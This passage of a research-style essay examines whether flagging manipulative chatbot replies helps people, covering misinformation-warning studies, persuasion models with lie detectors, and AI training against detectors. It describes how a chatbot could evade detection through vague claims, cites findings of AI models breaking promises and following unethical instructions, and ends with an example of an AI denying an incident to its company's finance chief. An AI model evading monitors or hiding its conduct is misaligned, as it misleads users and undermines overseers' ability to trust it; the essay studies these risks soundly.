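These readers are no better at telling true headlines from false ones, since d′ hasn't changed. They demand more before accepting any headline, and they now reject 30% of true ones instead of 5%. The gap between the shares of true and false headlines they accept still grows by 17 points, so discernment seems to improve when it is measured by subtracting one share from the other.

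Modirrousta-Galian and Higham used a more flexible version of this method, which compares people's answers at every point on the rating scale. In studies with comparable true and fake items, players didn't get better at telling true news from fake after the games, but they became more inclined to call all news false.

Simchon and colleagues later applied signal detection theory to 33 inoculation experiments and reached the opposite conclusion. Both games and videos made people better at telling reliable information from unreliable information, without making them more suspicious overall.

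The results probably differ partly because one set comes from five studies of two games and the other from 33 experiments that include videos. But the larger total doesn't settle the matter, as the psychologist Tom Stafford points out in *Helping people spot misinformation*. All 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. If they shared a flaw, such as fake headlines with unrealistically obvious signs of manipulation, pooling them would not remove it.

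Another large analysis supports the sceptics. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* pooled 30 experiments with 30,530 people and found that inoculation and media literacy training made people stricter about what they accepted as true, but no better at telling true from false. However, the result is stronger evidence about literacy training than about inoculation. According to the paper's supplement, 7,894 people received literacy training, while 2,711 received inoculation alone and 1,466 received it with feedback.

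A study's choice of headlines can also make participants appear generally distrustful. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, notes that some prebunking lessons lead people to rate ambiguous real news as slightly less reliable. It suggests that the mix of true and false items in a study may partly explain general scepticism. People who have just rated many fake headlines in a row might reasonably expect the next one to be fake too.

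*Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* checked for the same problem and gives some support to Simchon and colleagues. After a lesson on judging accuracy, people got slightly better at spotting false statements that argued for delaying climate action, and their judgments of true statements stayed practically the same. This is reassuring about side effects, though the improvement was only about 0.11 standard deviations.

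On current evidence, inoculation probably improves discernment modestly without causing much general distrust. Simchon and colleagues have by far the most evidence on inoculation itself, and their method could have detected such distrust. A large independent replication with realistic headlines would make the conclusion much more secure.

### Manipulative messages can be true

Even a lesson that works as intended may not help people judge what is true. A charity may describe a real famine in language meant to make readers feel guilty, and a company may calmly state a false price. Many inoculation studies avoid this problem by using invented posts that contain a manipulative tactic but no checkable claim.

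In *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*, Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues (2024) used headlines based on real examples of true and false news. They varied whether each headline contained emotional manipulation, so that emotional wording wasn't a sign of falsehood. Across five studies with 7,286 people, a video about emotional manipulation helped viewers recognise it but didn't help them tell true headlines from false ones.

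Viewers did get better at judging truth when the researchers combined the video with a prompt to think about accuracy. They improved because they believed true content more, the opposite of general distrust. Guo and colleagues found a similar benefit when they reminded language models that persuasive wording doesn't prove a claim false.

These results may also explain some of the disagreement about inoculation. If the unreliable headlines in an experiment use emotional language and the reliable ones don't, a lesson about emotional language will improve people's scores. It will help much less once honest writers use emotional language too.

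A manipulation flag could be correct about the tactic and still mislead someone about the facts. A chatbot that says "you'd be letting your family down if you skipped this vaccine" is applying pressure, but the vaccine may well be worth having. A flag could name the pressure and add that the advice may still be sound. None of the 2026 trials described so far compared that wording with a plain flag.

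People may also be able to judge truth better than they normally do. In the pooled analysis of 30 experiments, paying people for correct answers made them better at telling true from false without making them more skeptical overall. Accuracy prompts alone had no significant effect, which fits Pennycook and colleagues' finding that the prompt and the lesson work only together.

### Broad warnings and specific ones

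The clearest evidence of general distrust comes from interventions other than inoculation. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (2024), Hoes, Aitken and colleagues tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. The study did not test inoculation games or videos, though Stafford cites it as independent confirmation that inoculation makes people suspicious.

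Participants saw two Facebook posts containing one of the interventions, or no intervention. They then rated the accuracy of three true statements and two false ones on a scale from 1 to 4. The American results were as follows.

| What people saw | Belief in false statements | Belief in true statements |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checks that stressed who made the claim | −0.35 | −0.11 |
| Fact-checks that stressed the claim itself | −0.37 | No significant change |
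| Tips for spotting fake news | −0.14 | No significant change |
| Tips for spotting biased news | No significant change | −0.10 |
| News coverage of misinformation | −0.14 | −0.13 |
| The same coverage, with a note that misinformation is not widespread | −0.27 | −0.13 |

The fact-checks did the most good and relatively little harm. They were also the only interventions that made people in the United States better at telling true from false. The tips about bias made people doubt true statements more, but not false ones. They had the same effect in Poland. News coverage also made people there worse at telling true from false when it lacked the note about how common misinformation is. None of the interventions had a significant effect in Hong Kong.

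These effects are small, and in the United States they were gone a week later. Hoes and colleagues are still worried, because most people see far more true news than false, so even a slight loss of belief in true news could outweigh the benefit. A flagging tool would also keep issuing warnings, so people would not have a week without them to recover.

*Real Solutions for Fake News?* (2020), by Katherine Clayton and colleagues, compared a general warning about misleading information on social media with tags on particular headlines. The general warning reduced belief in true headlines as well as false ones. Tags on false headlines reduced belief in those headlines without affecting belief in the others.

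This supports using live flags rather than general warnings, provided the flags are accurate. A fact-checker has usually investigated a headline before tagging it, but a detector that flags a chatbot's description of a hotel because of its wording hasn't checked the hotel itself. Its flags may therefore work more like the tips about bias than like the fact-checks.

### Why backfire is rare

The fear that warnings backfire comes largely from a 2010 experiment by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler. They corrected the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion, and some conservatives became more convinced of it. If flagging manipulation had the same effect, it would help the manipulator.

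Later researchers have found the effect very hard to reproduce. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,100 people. They chose polarised issues, on which people should be most likely to hold on to their beliefs, but no correction backfired.

Unreliable questions may explain some of the earlier results. Briony Swire-Thompson and colleagues (2022) had people rate 21 false claims before and after corrections, and gave a control group the same questions without corrections. For every claim, some people gave a higher rating the second time, but corrections never made this more common. These apparent backfires were most frequent on questions that people answered inconsistently anyway. Without a control group, a researcher could easily mistake inconsistent answers for a reaction to the correction.

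Warning labels from fact-checkers didn't backfire among people who distrust fact-checkers, though they worked less well. In an analysis of 21 experiments with 14,133 people, described by the British Psychological Society (BPS), Cameron Martel and David Rand found that the labels reduced belief in false headlines by about 28% overall and by about 13% among those who trusted fact-checkers least.

So backfire is a weak reason to avoid flags. But nearly all of this research used fixed headlines or statements, and those experiments can't measure what happens when a chatbot answers back. A person who asks "are you manipulating me?" may get a charming denial that leaves them trusting the chatbot more than before.

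### When disclosure makes the advice worse

A warning can also do harm by changing how the adviser behaves, as Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore showed in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). They asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who could inspect the jar more closely sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high. In one version of the experiment, guessers learned about this conflict of interest.

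Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested about $20 on average when the conflict was secret and about $24 when the guessers knew about it. Guessers who knew discounted the suggestions more, but not enough, and they earned less than guessers who didn't know.

Advisers may have exaggerated because they expected guessers to discount what they said. They may also have felt freer to do so once the guesser had been warned. A chatbot has no conscience, but a company could still instruct it to praise Hotel A more strongly because users now discount its praise. The 2026 trials did not test this response, since their chatbots did not change their behaviour to make up for a warning.

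People may also follow advice they no longer trust. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that disclosing a conflict of interest made people trust an adviser less but feel more pressure to comply, because refusing would have implied that they thought the adviser was corrupt. The pressure was weaker when somebody else disclosed the conflict or when people could decide in private. This favours having a separate tool like AI Watchdog flag manipulation over having the chatbot disclose it. The pressure might matter most in companion apps, whose users may worry about hurting the chatbot's feelings.

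### What people infer when there is no flag

If a website tags some false headlines, readers may assume that it has checked the others and found nothing wrong. Gordon Pennycook, David Rand and two colleagues described this *implied truth effect* in 2020. They compared people who saw warnings on some false headlines with people who saw no warnings. The warnings reduced belief in the tagged headlines but slightly increased belief in false headlines without a tag.

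According to notes published on 1Cademy, a collaborative learning site, the implied truth effect in the experiment was almost a third the size of the warning effect, and 21.5% of participants assumed somebody had already checked the untagged headlines. But fact-checkers can tag only a small fraction of false claims. If there are more than about three untagged false headlines for each tagged one, the total increase in belief in the untagged headlines could outweigh the reduction for the tagged ones.

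In a second experiment, the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified. This removed the effect and slightly reversed it, presumably because an unmarked headline now looked unchecked rather than approved.

Tagging some headlines doesn't always make people believe the untagged ones more. Clayton and colleagues found that tags did not change belief in untagged headlines, whether true or false. Flagging tools could still produce this implied truth effect, but its size probably depends on how people think the tags work.

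With a live detector, people have more reason to draw conclusions from a missing flag, because the software checks every reply. They are right to relax a little when no flag appears. In the earlier example, 5% of the 1,000 replies are manipulative, but only 10 of the 865 unflagged ones are, or about 1.2%.

That reasoning fails if the manipulator learns to avoid the detector. If all 50 manipulative replies in the example escaped detection and nothing else changed, about 5.5% of unflagged replies would be manipulative. The absence of a flag would then give users no extra reason to trust a reply, but they couldn't know that.

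Smith and colleagues warn that an interface like DISARM could become a "protective honeypot", which keeps people talking to a manipulative chatbot because they feel safe. They suggest giving people an easy way to leave the conversation as well as tools for resisting manipulation. Their experiment couldn't show whether people would use an easy exit, because everyone had to send at least seven messages.

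### Honest messages with a false flag

When a detector wrongly flags an honest message, people may disregard accurate information. Psychologists call this the *tainted truth effect*. In *Fake Claims of Fake News* (2021), Melanie Freeze and colleagues showed people a news report and later warned some of them that it contained misinformation. When the warning was wrong, people found the accurate report less credible and discarded correct details from it.

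A label can make people distrust honest messages even if it doesn't call them false. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* reports that Americans trusted headlines less when they had an AI label, even if the headlines were true or a human had written them. This seems to conflict with Gallegos and colleagues' finding that such labels did not change how accurate people thought a policy message was. The results may differ because a policy message contains arguments people can weigh for themselves, while a headline gives them little to judge by except its source.

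Software that monitors information continuously has the same weakness. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which live monitoring helped people judge truth without measurably increasing their mental effort. But when the monitor made mistakes, it steered people away from accurate content.

Dishonest people can exploit this kind of doubt. When the public knows that convincing fakes exist, a liar can more easily deny a genuine recording, an advantage that the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the *liar's dividend*. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and colleagues tested it on more than 15,000 Americans, using stories about real political scandals. Politicians who falsely called a written report misinformation kept more support than those who apologised or said nothing. The tactic was largely ineffective against video.

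Flagging tools could provide a similar excuse. A company caught selling a harmful product might point out that a detector had flagged its critics' messages as manipulative. No one knows how well this would work, but it would be easier if users knew the detector often made mistakes.

### Trust in the 2026 chatbot experiments

The political warnings that Orchinik and Rand tested did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI. Trust fell by an estimated 0.83 points on a 100-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 2.35 points to a rise of 0.69. That rules out a large loss of trust, but not one similar in size to the warnings' effect on persuasion, which fell by only about 2.1 points, also on a 100-point scale.

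In the DISARM trial, people trusted the chatbot's intentions much less when they saw flags, rating them 3.51 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 5.02 without flags. This distrust was justified rather than general, because the chatbot really was pursuing a harmful aim. People who saw flags also thought it less capable, although that difference was smaller. Once they distrusted the chatbot, they may have marked it down on everything else.

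Smith and colleagues also asked people about their trust in AI assistants in general, once before the conversation and again after revealing the manipulation. Trust fell both among people who had seen flags and among those who hadn't, by similar amounts on three of the four questions. On the fourth, whether AI assistants have their users' best interests in mind, trust fell about 0.32 standard deviations further among people who had seen flags.

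By the second survey, everyone knew that the chatbot had manipulated them, so the trial can't show how flags alone would affect general trust. Some of the lost trust may also be justified. A person who thought that AI assistants always put users first, and then used one that didn't, has corrected a false belief. The loss becomes harmful if that person then rejects good advice from a different assistant.

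In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the intent disclosure lowered opinions of both the chatbot and the campaign. People who saw the disclosure rated the chatbot 5 points colder on a 100-point scale than people who saw only the identity label. They also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties, each by about a third of a point on a 7-point scale. The identity label had no such effects.

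The campaign had told its chatbot to hide its purpose, so some disapproval seems fair. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that governments and other public bodies might also want to use persuasive chatbots, for instance to inform people and build support during a crisis. They could lose goodwill by making an honest disclosure, even if everything the chatbot said was true. The researchers did not test whether people's disapproval spread from the campaign to the policy's other supporters.

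These results are hard to judge because lower trust can also protect people. In the AI Watchdog trial, people who trusted AI more accepted more of the manipulative chatbot's suggestions (a correlation of 0.22) and reported noticing less manipulation (−0.33). A warning that reduced trust in all chatbots might well have reduced compliance in that trial, but it would probably also have reduced compliance with good suggestions, which the trial did not measure.

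### Flags on an honest chatbot

To measure discernment directly, a trial has to show the same tool to people who are talking to an honest chatbot, and most of the 2026 trials did not. Everyone in the DISARM trial talked to a manipulative chatbot. AI Watchdog's detector raised about four alerts per person on replies where the researchers had planned no manipulation, but participants made decisions only after the manipulative replies, so the effect of those false alerts on their choices is unknown.

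The warden experiment by Wachowiak and colleagues comes closest to answering this question, because half of its conversations were with honest chatbots. The warden cut the success rate of manipulative chatbots by 35 percentage points, but it also cut the share of people who made the right choice with an honest chatbot by 8.6 points. By this measure, the warden improved discernment, because it hurt manipulators much more than honest advisers.

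Whether the warden helps overall depends on how common manipulation is. If successful manipulation and a wrong choice after honest advice are equally bad, the warden does more good than harm only when more than about 20% of conversations are manipulative. That might be true for some companion apps or sales chatbots, but probably not for a general assistant. The 20% figure is rough because it comes from a single experiment with 120 people. The warden in that experiment also gave advice as well as warnings, so a simple flag might harm honest conversations less, but it might also do less to stop manipulators.

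Warning people in advance can have a similar drawback. DiGiuseppe and Robison's message about ChatGPT's bias made people more likely to keep their economic misconceptions.

A better test would randomly assign people to an honest or a manipulative chatbot, with or without flags, and give them a real choice with a known best answer. It should use a working detector that makes mistakes, because a perfect one would never flag an honest reply, and the test couldn't measure the harm from false alarms. The AI Watchdog experiment already includes most of this design. It would mainly need to add choices after the honest replies and check whether people still follow good suggestions when the tool flags them.

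## What does theory predict persuaders will do when lies can be flagged?

In one economic model, a persuader responds to a weak lie detector by lying more, and the people who rely on the detector decide no better than they would without it. In the same model, a strong detector protects people only if the persuader has to make specific claims. Other models predict that detection reduces lying. When researchers tested the first prediction in a laboratory, human persuaders did not lie more.

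Unlike the chatbots in the 2026 trials, the persuaders in these models know about the detector and choose the best response to it. But the models mostly deal with lies, meaning false claims, whereas AI Watchdog's detector looks for manipulative wording.

### A company, a traveller and a detector

*Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Min and Ederer, 2025) describes a *sender* who wants a *receiver* to take a particular action. Its model extends Bayesian persuasion, a 2011 theory by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow. "Bayesian" means that the receiver revises beliefs by the rules of probability, so the sender can't rely on gullibility.

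Suppose the sender is the company behind a travel chatbot and the receiver is a traveller. Hotel A either suits the traveller or doesn't. The company wants a booking in both cases, while the traveller wants to book only if the hotel is suitable. Three numbers describe the situation:

- The *prior*, μ, is the probability that Hotel A is suitable, as the traveller sees it before hearing from the chatbot. Here it is 1/3.
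- The *action threshold*, t, is how likely the hotel must be to suit the traveller before the traveller will book. Here it is 1/2.
- The detection probability, q, is the chance that the detector flags a lie. In the basic model, it never flags a true statement.

The company decides in advance how often the chatbot will lie, and the traveller knows this rate. The chatbot then learns whether the hotel is suitable and makes a claim. The traveller sees the claim and any flag, works out how likely the hotel is to be suitable, and decides whether to book. With a prior of 1/3 and a threshold of 1/2, a traveller who learned nothing from the chatbot would not book.

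### Why a detector can lead to more lies

Imagine 600 such travellers. Hotel A suits 200 of them and doesn't suit the other 400.

Without a detector, the chatbot recommends the hotel to all 200 travellers it suits and to 200 of those it doesn't. Half of the recommendations are true, which is just enough for travellers to act on them, so the company gets 400 bookings.

If the chatbot went on lying to 200 people, a detector that flags one lie in five would flag 40 of the lies. Travellers would then see 200 true recommendations and 160 false ones without a flag, so an unflagged recommendation would be true about 56% of the time, which is more than travellers need. The company can therefore have the chatbot lie to 250 people. The detector flags 50 of those lies and misses 200, so the company still gets 400 bookings.

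| Chance that a lie is flagged (q) | Lies to the 400 travellers the hotel doesn't suit | Bookings out of 600 | Right decisions out of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 (50%) | 400 | 400 |
| 0.2 | 250 (62.5%) | 400 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 400 (100%) | 400 | 400 |
| 0.8 | 375 (about 94%) | 300 | 500 |

Up to q = 0.5, the company persuades two-thirds of travellers whatever the detector does. Travellers make 400 right decisions, the same number as if they ignored the chatbot and never booked, so they would have no reason to pay for such a detector.

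The general formula follows from the same reasoning. Let x be the share of unsuitable cases in which the chatbot lies. The probability that an unflagged recommendation is true is:

μ ÷ (μ + (1 − μ) × x × (1 − q))

The company raises x until this probability falls to the traveller's threshold, t. Solving for x gives:

x = μ(1 − t) ÷ (t(1 − μ)(1 − q))

As q rises, x rises just enough to keep x(1 − q), the share of unsuitable cases in which a lie escapes detection, constant. The chance of persuading the traveller therefore stays at μ ÷ t, or 2/3 in the example. This continues until x reaches 1 and the chatbot can't lie any more often. The detector starts to help only when q exceeds:

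1 − μ(1 − t) ÷ (t(1 − μ))

In the example, a detector helps once it catches more than 50% of lies, but this threshold depends heavily on how sceptical people are to begin with. If travellers initially thought there was a 45% chance that the hotel was suitable, the threshold would be about 18%. If they thought the chance was only 10%, it would be about 89%. Sceptical people need a better detector because they believe the chatbot only if it rarely lies, which leaves it more room to increase its lying when a detector is introduced.

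AI Watchdog's detector flagged about 87% of planned manipulations, far above the 50% needed in the example, but the test made detection easy.

### Strong detectors and vague claims

At q = 0.8, the company can no longer make up for detection by lying to more people. If the chatbot recommended the hotel to everyone, the detector would flag 320 of the 400 lies, leaving 280 bookings.

Min and Ederer find that the company can do slightly better if the chatbot sometimes tells travellers that a suitable hotel is unsuitable. The detector flags most of these lies, which reveals that the hotel is suitable, and the traveller books. Because the detector misses some, an unflagged "this hotel doesn't suit you" might also be a lie, and this is likely enough that travellers book after hearing it too. The company gets 300 bookings, a success rate of 1/2.

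A real company is unlikely to call its own hotel bad in the hope that the lie will be flagged. The strategy works only because the model has two possible states, so a flag on one claim proves the other is true. Min and Ederer show that with three or more states, the sender's best strategy makes the detector useless, however accurate it is. To see how this could happen, suppose a hotel can be excellent, average or terrible. A chatbot that describes both excellent and terrible hotels as average is lying each time, but a flag appears equally often for both, so it doesn't help the traveller tell them apart.

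Vague claims have the same effect even with two states. The chatbot could say "Hotel A may suit you" to all 200 travellers the hotel suits and to 200 of the 400 it doesn't, and tell the other 200 that it doesn't suit them. None of these statements is false, so even a perfect lie detector would flag nothing, and the company would still get its 400 bookings.

This is a more serious problem for flagging tools than the extra lying, because a chatbot can easily be vague. A detector that also looked for slanted or evasive wording might catch some of these replies, but an honest adviser who was unsure would also say "may suit you".

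*Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (Lukyanov and Safaryan, 2026) models a sender who addresses a large audience. Each person can check the facts with some effort, and any claim that people can check must be true. When checking gets easier, the sender gives the public less information, because people are more likely to check bold claims. If checking gets easier still, the sender starts falsifying evidence, for instance by inventing engagement figures.

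The size of the audience may matter. Lukyanov and Safaryan contrast their result with a 2023 model by Ludmila Matysková and Alfonso Montes, in which a sender facing one receiver may give more information so that the receiver won't bother to check. A chatbot talks to one person at a time, so it may resemble that sender more than it resembles a politician addressing a crowd.

### Commitment, accuracy and penalties

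The company in Min and Ederer's model has to stick to the lying rate it announced. This is a strong assumption, since a chatbot that knows the hotel is unsuitable always has a reason to lie once more. AI systems don't seem naturally good at keeping such commitments. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that leading AI models readily broke public promises in strategic games when doing so served their interests.

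Reputation can partly replace commitment. *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (2020) shows how a patient sender who deals with receivers repeatedly can have reason to behave almost as if committed. A travel company that wants customers next year fits this description better than a scammer who needs to fool each victim only once.

Min and Ederer also consider a sender whose commitment holds only some of the time. Their main results still apply if it holds often enough. With a weaker commitment, a better detector can harm the receiver. If the company's commitment holds one time in three, travellers in the example make the right decision about 75% of the time when the detector catches just under 25% of lies, but only 67% of the time when it catches just over 25%. This is because unflagged recommendations are too unreliable to persuade anyone until the detector reaches that point,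 when they become credible enough for the company to exploit.

Travellers must also know how accurate the detector is. Suppose they think it catches half of all lies when it catches only a fifth. The chatbot could then recommend Hotel A to all 600 people. The detector would flag 80 of the 400 lies, and travellers would believe the other 320. They would make only 280 right decisions, compared with 400 if they had ignored the chatbot. If they instead thought the detector caught a fifth of lies when it caught half, the company would have to limit its lies to 250, and travellers would make 475 right decisions. A toolmaker who exaggerates a detector's accuracy could leave users worse off than they would be without it.

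The most important assumption may be that the sender's only penalty for a flagged lie is the lost booking. Suppose the company also pays a fine for each flagged lie. With a detector that catches one lie in five, the company gains four bookings for every fine, on average, so lying stops being worthwhile if the fine exceeds the profit from four bookings. With a detector that catches half of all lies, the fine only has to exceed the profit from one booking. A weak detector that fails to help travellers directly could therefore still deter lies if a regulator used its flags as evidence.

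Experiments partly support this. Behnk, Barreda-Tarrazona and García-Gallego (2017) let receivers penalize senders severely at no cost to themselves, and this substantially reduced deception. Deception fell about as much when receivers had a 50% chance of learning what the sender had done as when they always found out.

Penalties for lying may even help the sender. *Truth and Deception* (2026) models two costs to the sender, one for making a false statement and another for leaving someone with a false belief. When the cost of misleading people is low, raising the cost of lying makes the sender better off. The sender exaggerates less, and this saves more than the sender loses from the higher cost of the remaining exaggeration.

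But a detector that makes mistakes would also punish honest companies, and false flags do harm even without fines. If the detector catches 20% of lies and also flags 5% of true recommendations, the company's bookings fall from 400 to 380. Travellers still make only 400 right decisions, because some now turn down a suitable hotel.

### Models in which detection reduces lying

Min and Ederer contrast their prediction with a 2018 model by Wioletta Dziuda and Christian Salas, in which lie detection does reduce lying. The main difference is that the sender in the 2018 model makes no commitment and chooses what to say after learning the truth, which economists call *cheap talk*. Such games often have several possible outcomes, and to narrow them down to one, Dziuda and Salas needed extra assumptions about how receivers interpret unexpected messages.

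Commitment plausibly matters because it gives the sender a reason to limit its lies. In the travel example, the company at first lies to only half of the unsuited travellers, so that people will believe the chatbot. When a detector makes its claims more credible, it can lie more. A sender who can't commit doesn't hold back in this way, because people already expect it to lie whenever lying benefits it.

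*Cheap Talk and Lie Detection* (Tam and Sadakane, 2022) models a receiver who can pay to check a sender's claim. In the outcome that is best for the receiver, senders with the best products make precise, truthful claims, and senders with the worst products copy them. The receiver checks some of these claims at random. Senders with middling products make a vague claim, which the receiver never checks. This vagueness is less harmful than in Min and Ederer's model because the receiver can infer from it that the product is neither very good nor very bad.

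Yang, Yao and Zhou (2025), in *Strategic Disinformation Generation and Detection*, find that better detection can increase or reduce lying. When a detector catches few lies, improving it makes unflagged claims more persuasive, so senders with poor products lie more. When it already catches many, further improvement makes lying too likely to fail, so they lie less. Studies could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether detection encourages lying, depending on whether they tested only weak detectors or only strong ones.

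Yang and colleagues also work out how to design the best detector. It should have the lowest possible false-positive rate for its true-positive rate, but it should not flag as many lies as it can, because beyond some point the harm from extra false flags outweighs the benefit of catching more lies. As the underlying software improves, the best detector may even flag a smaller share of false messages. A company that advertises how many suspicious replies its tool flags may therefore be using the wrong measure of quality.

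### Human senders did not lie more

Samad and Rentschler, in *Bayesian Persuasion with Fact-Checking*, tested the prediction with 240 students at Utah State University. A computer drew a ball from an urn containing one red and two blue balls. The receiver earned $2 for correctly guessing the ball's colour, and the sender earned $2 if the receiver guessed red. The numbers match the hotel example, with a red ball in place of a suitable hotel.

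In each round of Samad and Rentschler's experiment, senders committed to how often they would lie about each colour, as the theory assumes they can. Receivers saw this choice along with the message and any flag. The chance that a lie was flagged was 0%, 25%, 50% or 75%, depending on the group. Everyone played 20 paid rounds.

The theory predicted that senders would lie about a blue ball 50% of the time without flags, 67% of the time when a lie had a 25% chance of being flagged, and every time when that chance was 50%. But Samad and Rentschler found no meaningful change in lying as detection improved. Receivers behaved roughly as the theory assumes, and were more likely to guess a colour when the evidence for it was stronger. The flags therefore helped them. If senders lied half the time regardless of the detection rate, catching half of all lies would raise the share of correct guesses from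 67% to 83%.

Samad and Rentschler think the senders may have disliked lying, failed to work out the best strategy or doubted that receivers would reason so carefully. The explanation matters for flagging tools because a dislike of lying might last, but a company with thousands of conversations to learn from could discover the best strategy by trial and error. The students had little chance or reason to do so in twenty rounds for $2 each.

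In another experiment by the same researchers, senders paid to make their messages more accurate (Rentschler and Samad, *Reducing misinformation on social media*, 2026). Checks that deleted 25% of false messages did not change how much accuracy senders paid for. Senders paid for substantially more accuracy when two of them competed, but adding checks to the competition reduced that amount. Perhaps they relied on the checks to catch errors they would otherwise have paid to avoid. Detection did not make senders more dishonest in either experiment, but it gave them no lasting reason to be more careful.

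### Would an AI share the aversion to lying?

People often tell the truth even when a lie would pay better. In one experiment in *Why Don't People Lie More*, senders recorded a video to persuade someone. The share who chose to lie was 6% when true and false videos paid the same, and 33% when a believed lie paid double.

Some of this honesty may come from overestimating how much more convincing the truth is, rather than from a moral preference. A persuader with good data on which messages work would not make that mistake. The human reluctance also seems to apply mainly to direct lies, since *Deceptive Communication* (Alempaki, Burdea and Read, 2021) reports that people prefer partial truths.

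*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models as senders in a cheap-talk game without a detector. Each model was given a number between 0 and 1 and sent a message about it to a receiver, whose goal was to estimate the number accurately. The model's payoff was highest when the estimate was a set amount too high.

In theory, the sender should be vague. If it wants the estimate to be 0.12 too high, the most it can credibly reveal is whether the number is above or below 0.26. The models instead tended to report the true number plus their bias, so 0.50 became 0.62. These reports were false, but a receiver who knew the pattern could subtract 0.12 to recover the true number. Telling the models to be honest or to maximise their payoff made almost no difference.

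So the models were willing to lie, but not very strategically. Hasani Balyani and colleagues also gave them a hint about how many ranges the theory allows. With the hint, reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, stated a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the size of the bias. These models could play the game much better than they did by default, so a company might only need a better prompt to get the behaviour the theory predicts.

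A company that uses a chatbot instead of human staff may also lose a check on dishonesty. A salesperson told to recommend the wrong hotel to most customers might refuse or resign. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025) reports that AI models were far more likely than people to carry out fully unethical instructions. Rules against cheating on the specific task reduced this but usually did not eliminate it. Whether a chatbot refuses depends on how its developer trained it, including any training against a detector.

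### When honesty can also pay

In Min and Ederer's model, the company has no honest way to win a booking from a traveller whom Hotel A doesn't suit. A real company could improve the hotel, cut the price or earn a commission on a better hotel. Computer scientists study this kind of choice as *strategic classification*, where people change their behaviour to get a favourable decision from a classifier (software that sorts cases into categories). They may really improve, or they may *game* the classifier by changing only what it measures.

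*Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) models banks that use software to decide who gets a loan. A loan is worth 50 to applicants. Those who can't yet afford one can improve their finances at a cost of 5 or fake their application at a cost of 1. Over time, banks and applicants copy strategies that have done well.

If banks with moderate standards can't detect fakes, applicants always do better by faking than by improving, because both work at moderate banks and fail at strict ones, but faking is cheaper. From every starting point that Couto and colleagues tested, the banks eventually became strict. Unqualified applicants kept faking without success, while qualified ones had to spend money to look even better. A detector could similarly burden honest persuaders if they had to rewrite good advice to avoid false flags.

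When moderate banks could detect every fake, 96% of starting points led to a much better outcome, in which banks kept moderate standards, unqualified applicants improved and qualified ones had no extra costs.

Detection may not have to be perfect for this to happen. Suppose all banks have moderate standards and catch a share q of fakes. Improving earns an applicant 50 − 5 = 45, and faking earns 50(1 − q) − 1 on average. Improving is better once q exceeds 8%, far below the 50% needed in the hotel example, because the applicant has an honest route to the same reward. If improving cost 40 instead of 5, banks would have to catch more than 78% of fakes.

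When perfect detection is impossible, Couto and colleagues suggest telling rejected applicants how to qualify. In their model, this often leads applicants to improve, but it can also produce cycles in which banks relax their standards, faking spreads, and banks become strict again. A flagging tool could also tell a company why it flagged a reply, but the company could use the explanation to avoid being flagged. Couto and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that strict banks still catch applicants who fake.

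Standards can also encourage improvement if their designers expect gaming. In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), a firm that anticipates gaming sets a stricter threshold than one that doesn't, which pushes applicants towards real improvement. But according to earlier work summarised in *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026), improvement has to achieve more for the same effort than every available form of gaming. A detector that catches false claims about Hotel A would therefore do little to improve the hotel if the chatbot could get the same bookings with a vague recommendation.

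## Do AI systems trained against a detector become honest or harder to detect?

Either can happen. In the main experiment on this question, language models trained with the help of a lie detector lied in more than 85% of their answers under some conditions and in fewer than 25% under others. They tended to become honest when the detector caught nearly all lies, when training gave them little chance to try different answers, or when training kept them close to an honest starting model.

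The experiment dealt with factual lies, and its detector read the model's internal activity. A consumer tool normally can't access the internal activity of a company's chatbot, so it has to judge from text, and manipulation is harder to define than a lie. Newer studies of persuasive chatbots and simulated influence accounts partly address these differences.

### How a verdict becomes a training signal

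The company in Min and Ederer's model calculates its best response to a detector, while an AI system can find one by trial and error. In *reinforcement learning*, the system produces many answers, a program gives each one a score called a *reward*, and training adjusts the system to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Suppose the company behind the Paris chatbot uses a reward that rises with bookings at Hotel A and falls when a detector flags a reply. Fair replies then earn more reward than manipulative replies that get flagged, but less than manipulative replies that the detector misses, since those also avoid the penalty and probably bring in more bookings. Whether the chatbot learns to be honest or to evade the detector depends largely on whether it happens to produce manipulative replies that escape detection during training.

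A detector can influence training even if its output is not part of the reward. Developers often show reviewers two answers, ask which is better, and train the model on their choices. If reviewers can see the detector's flags, the flags affect their choices and therefore the model. Developers have a good reason to show reviewers the flags, since people often miss false claims and expert reviewers are expensive.

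### Rewarding lies that escape detection

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested this kind of training. They built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with background information, a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, the AI behind an entertainment app has a log showing that it recommended unsuitable content to children. The company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

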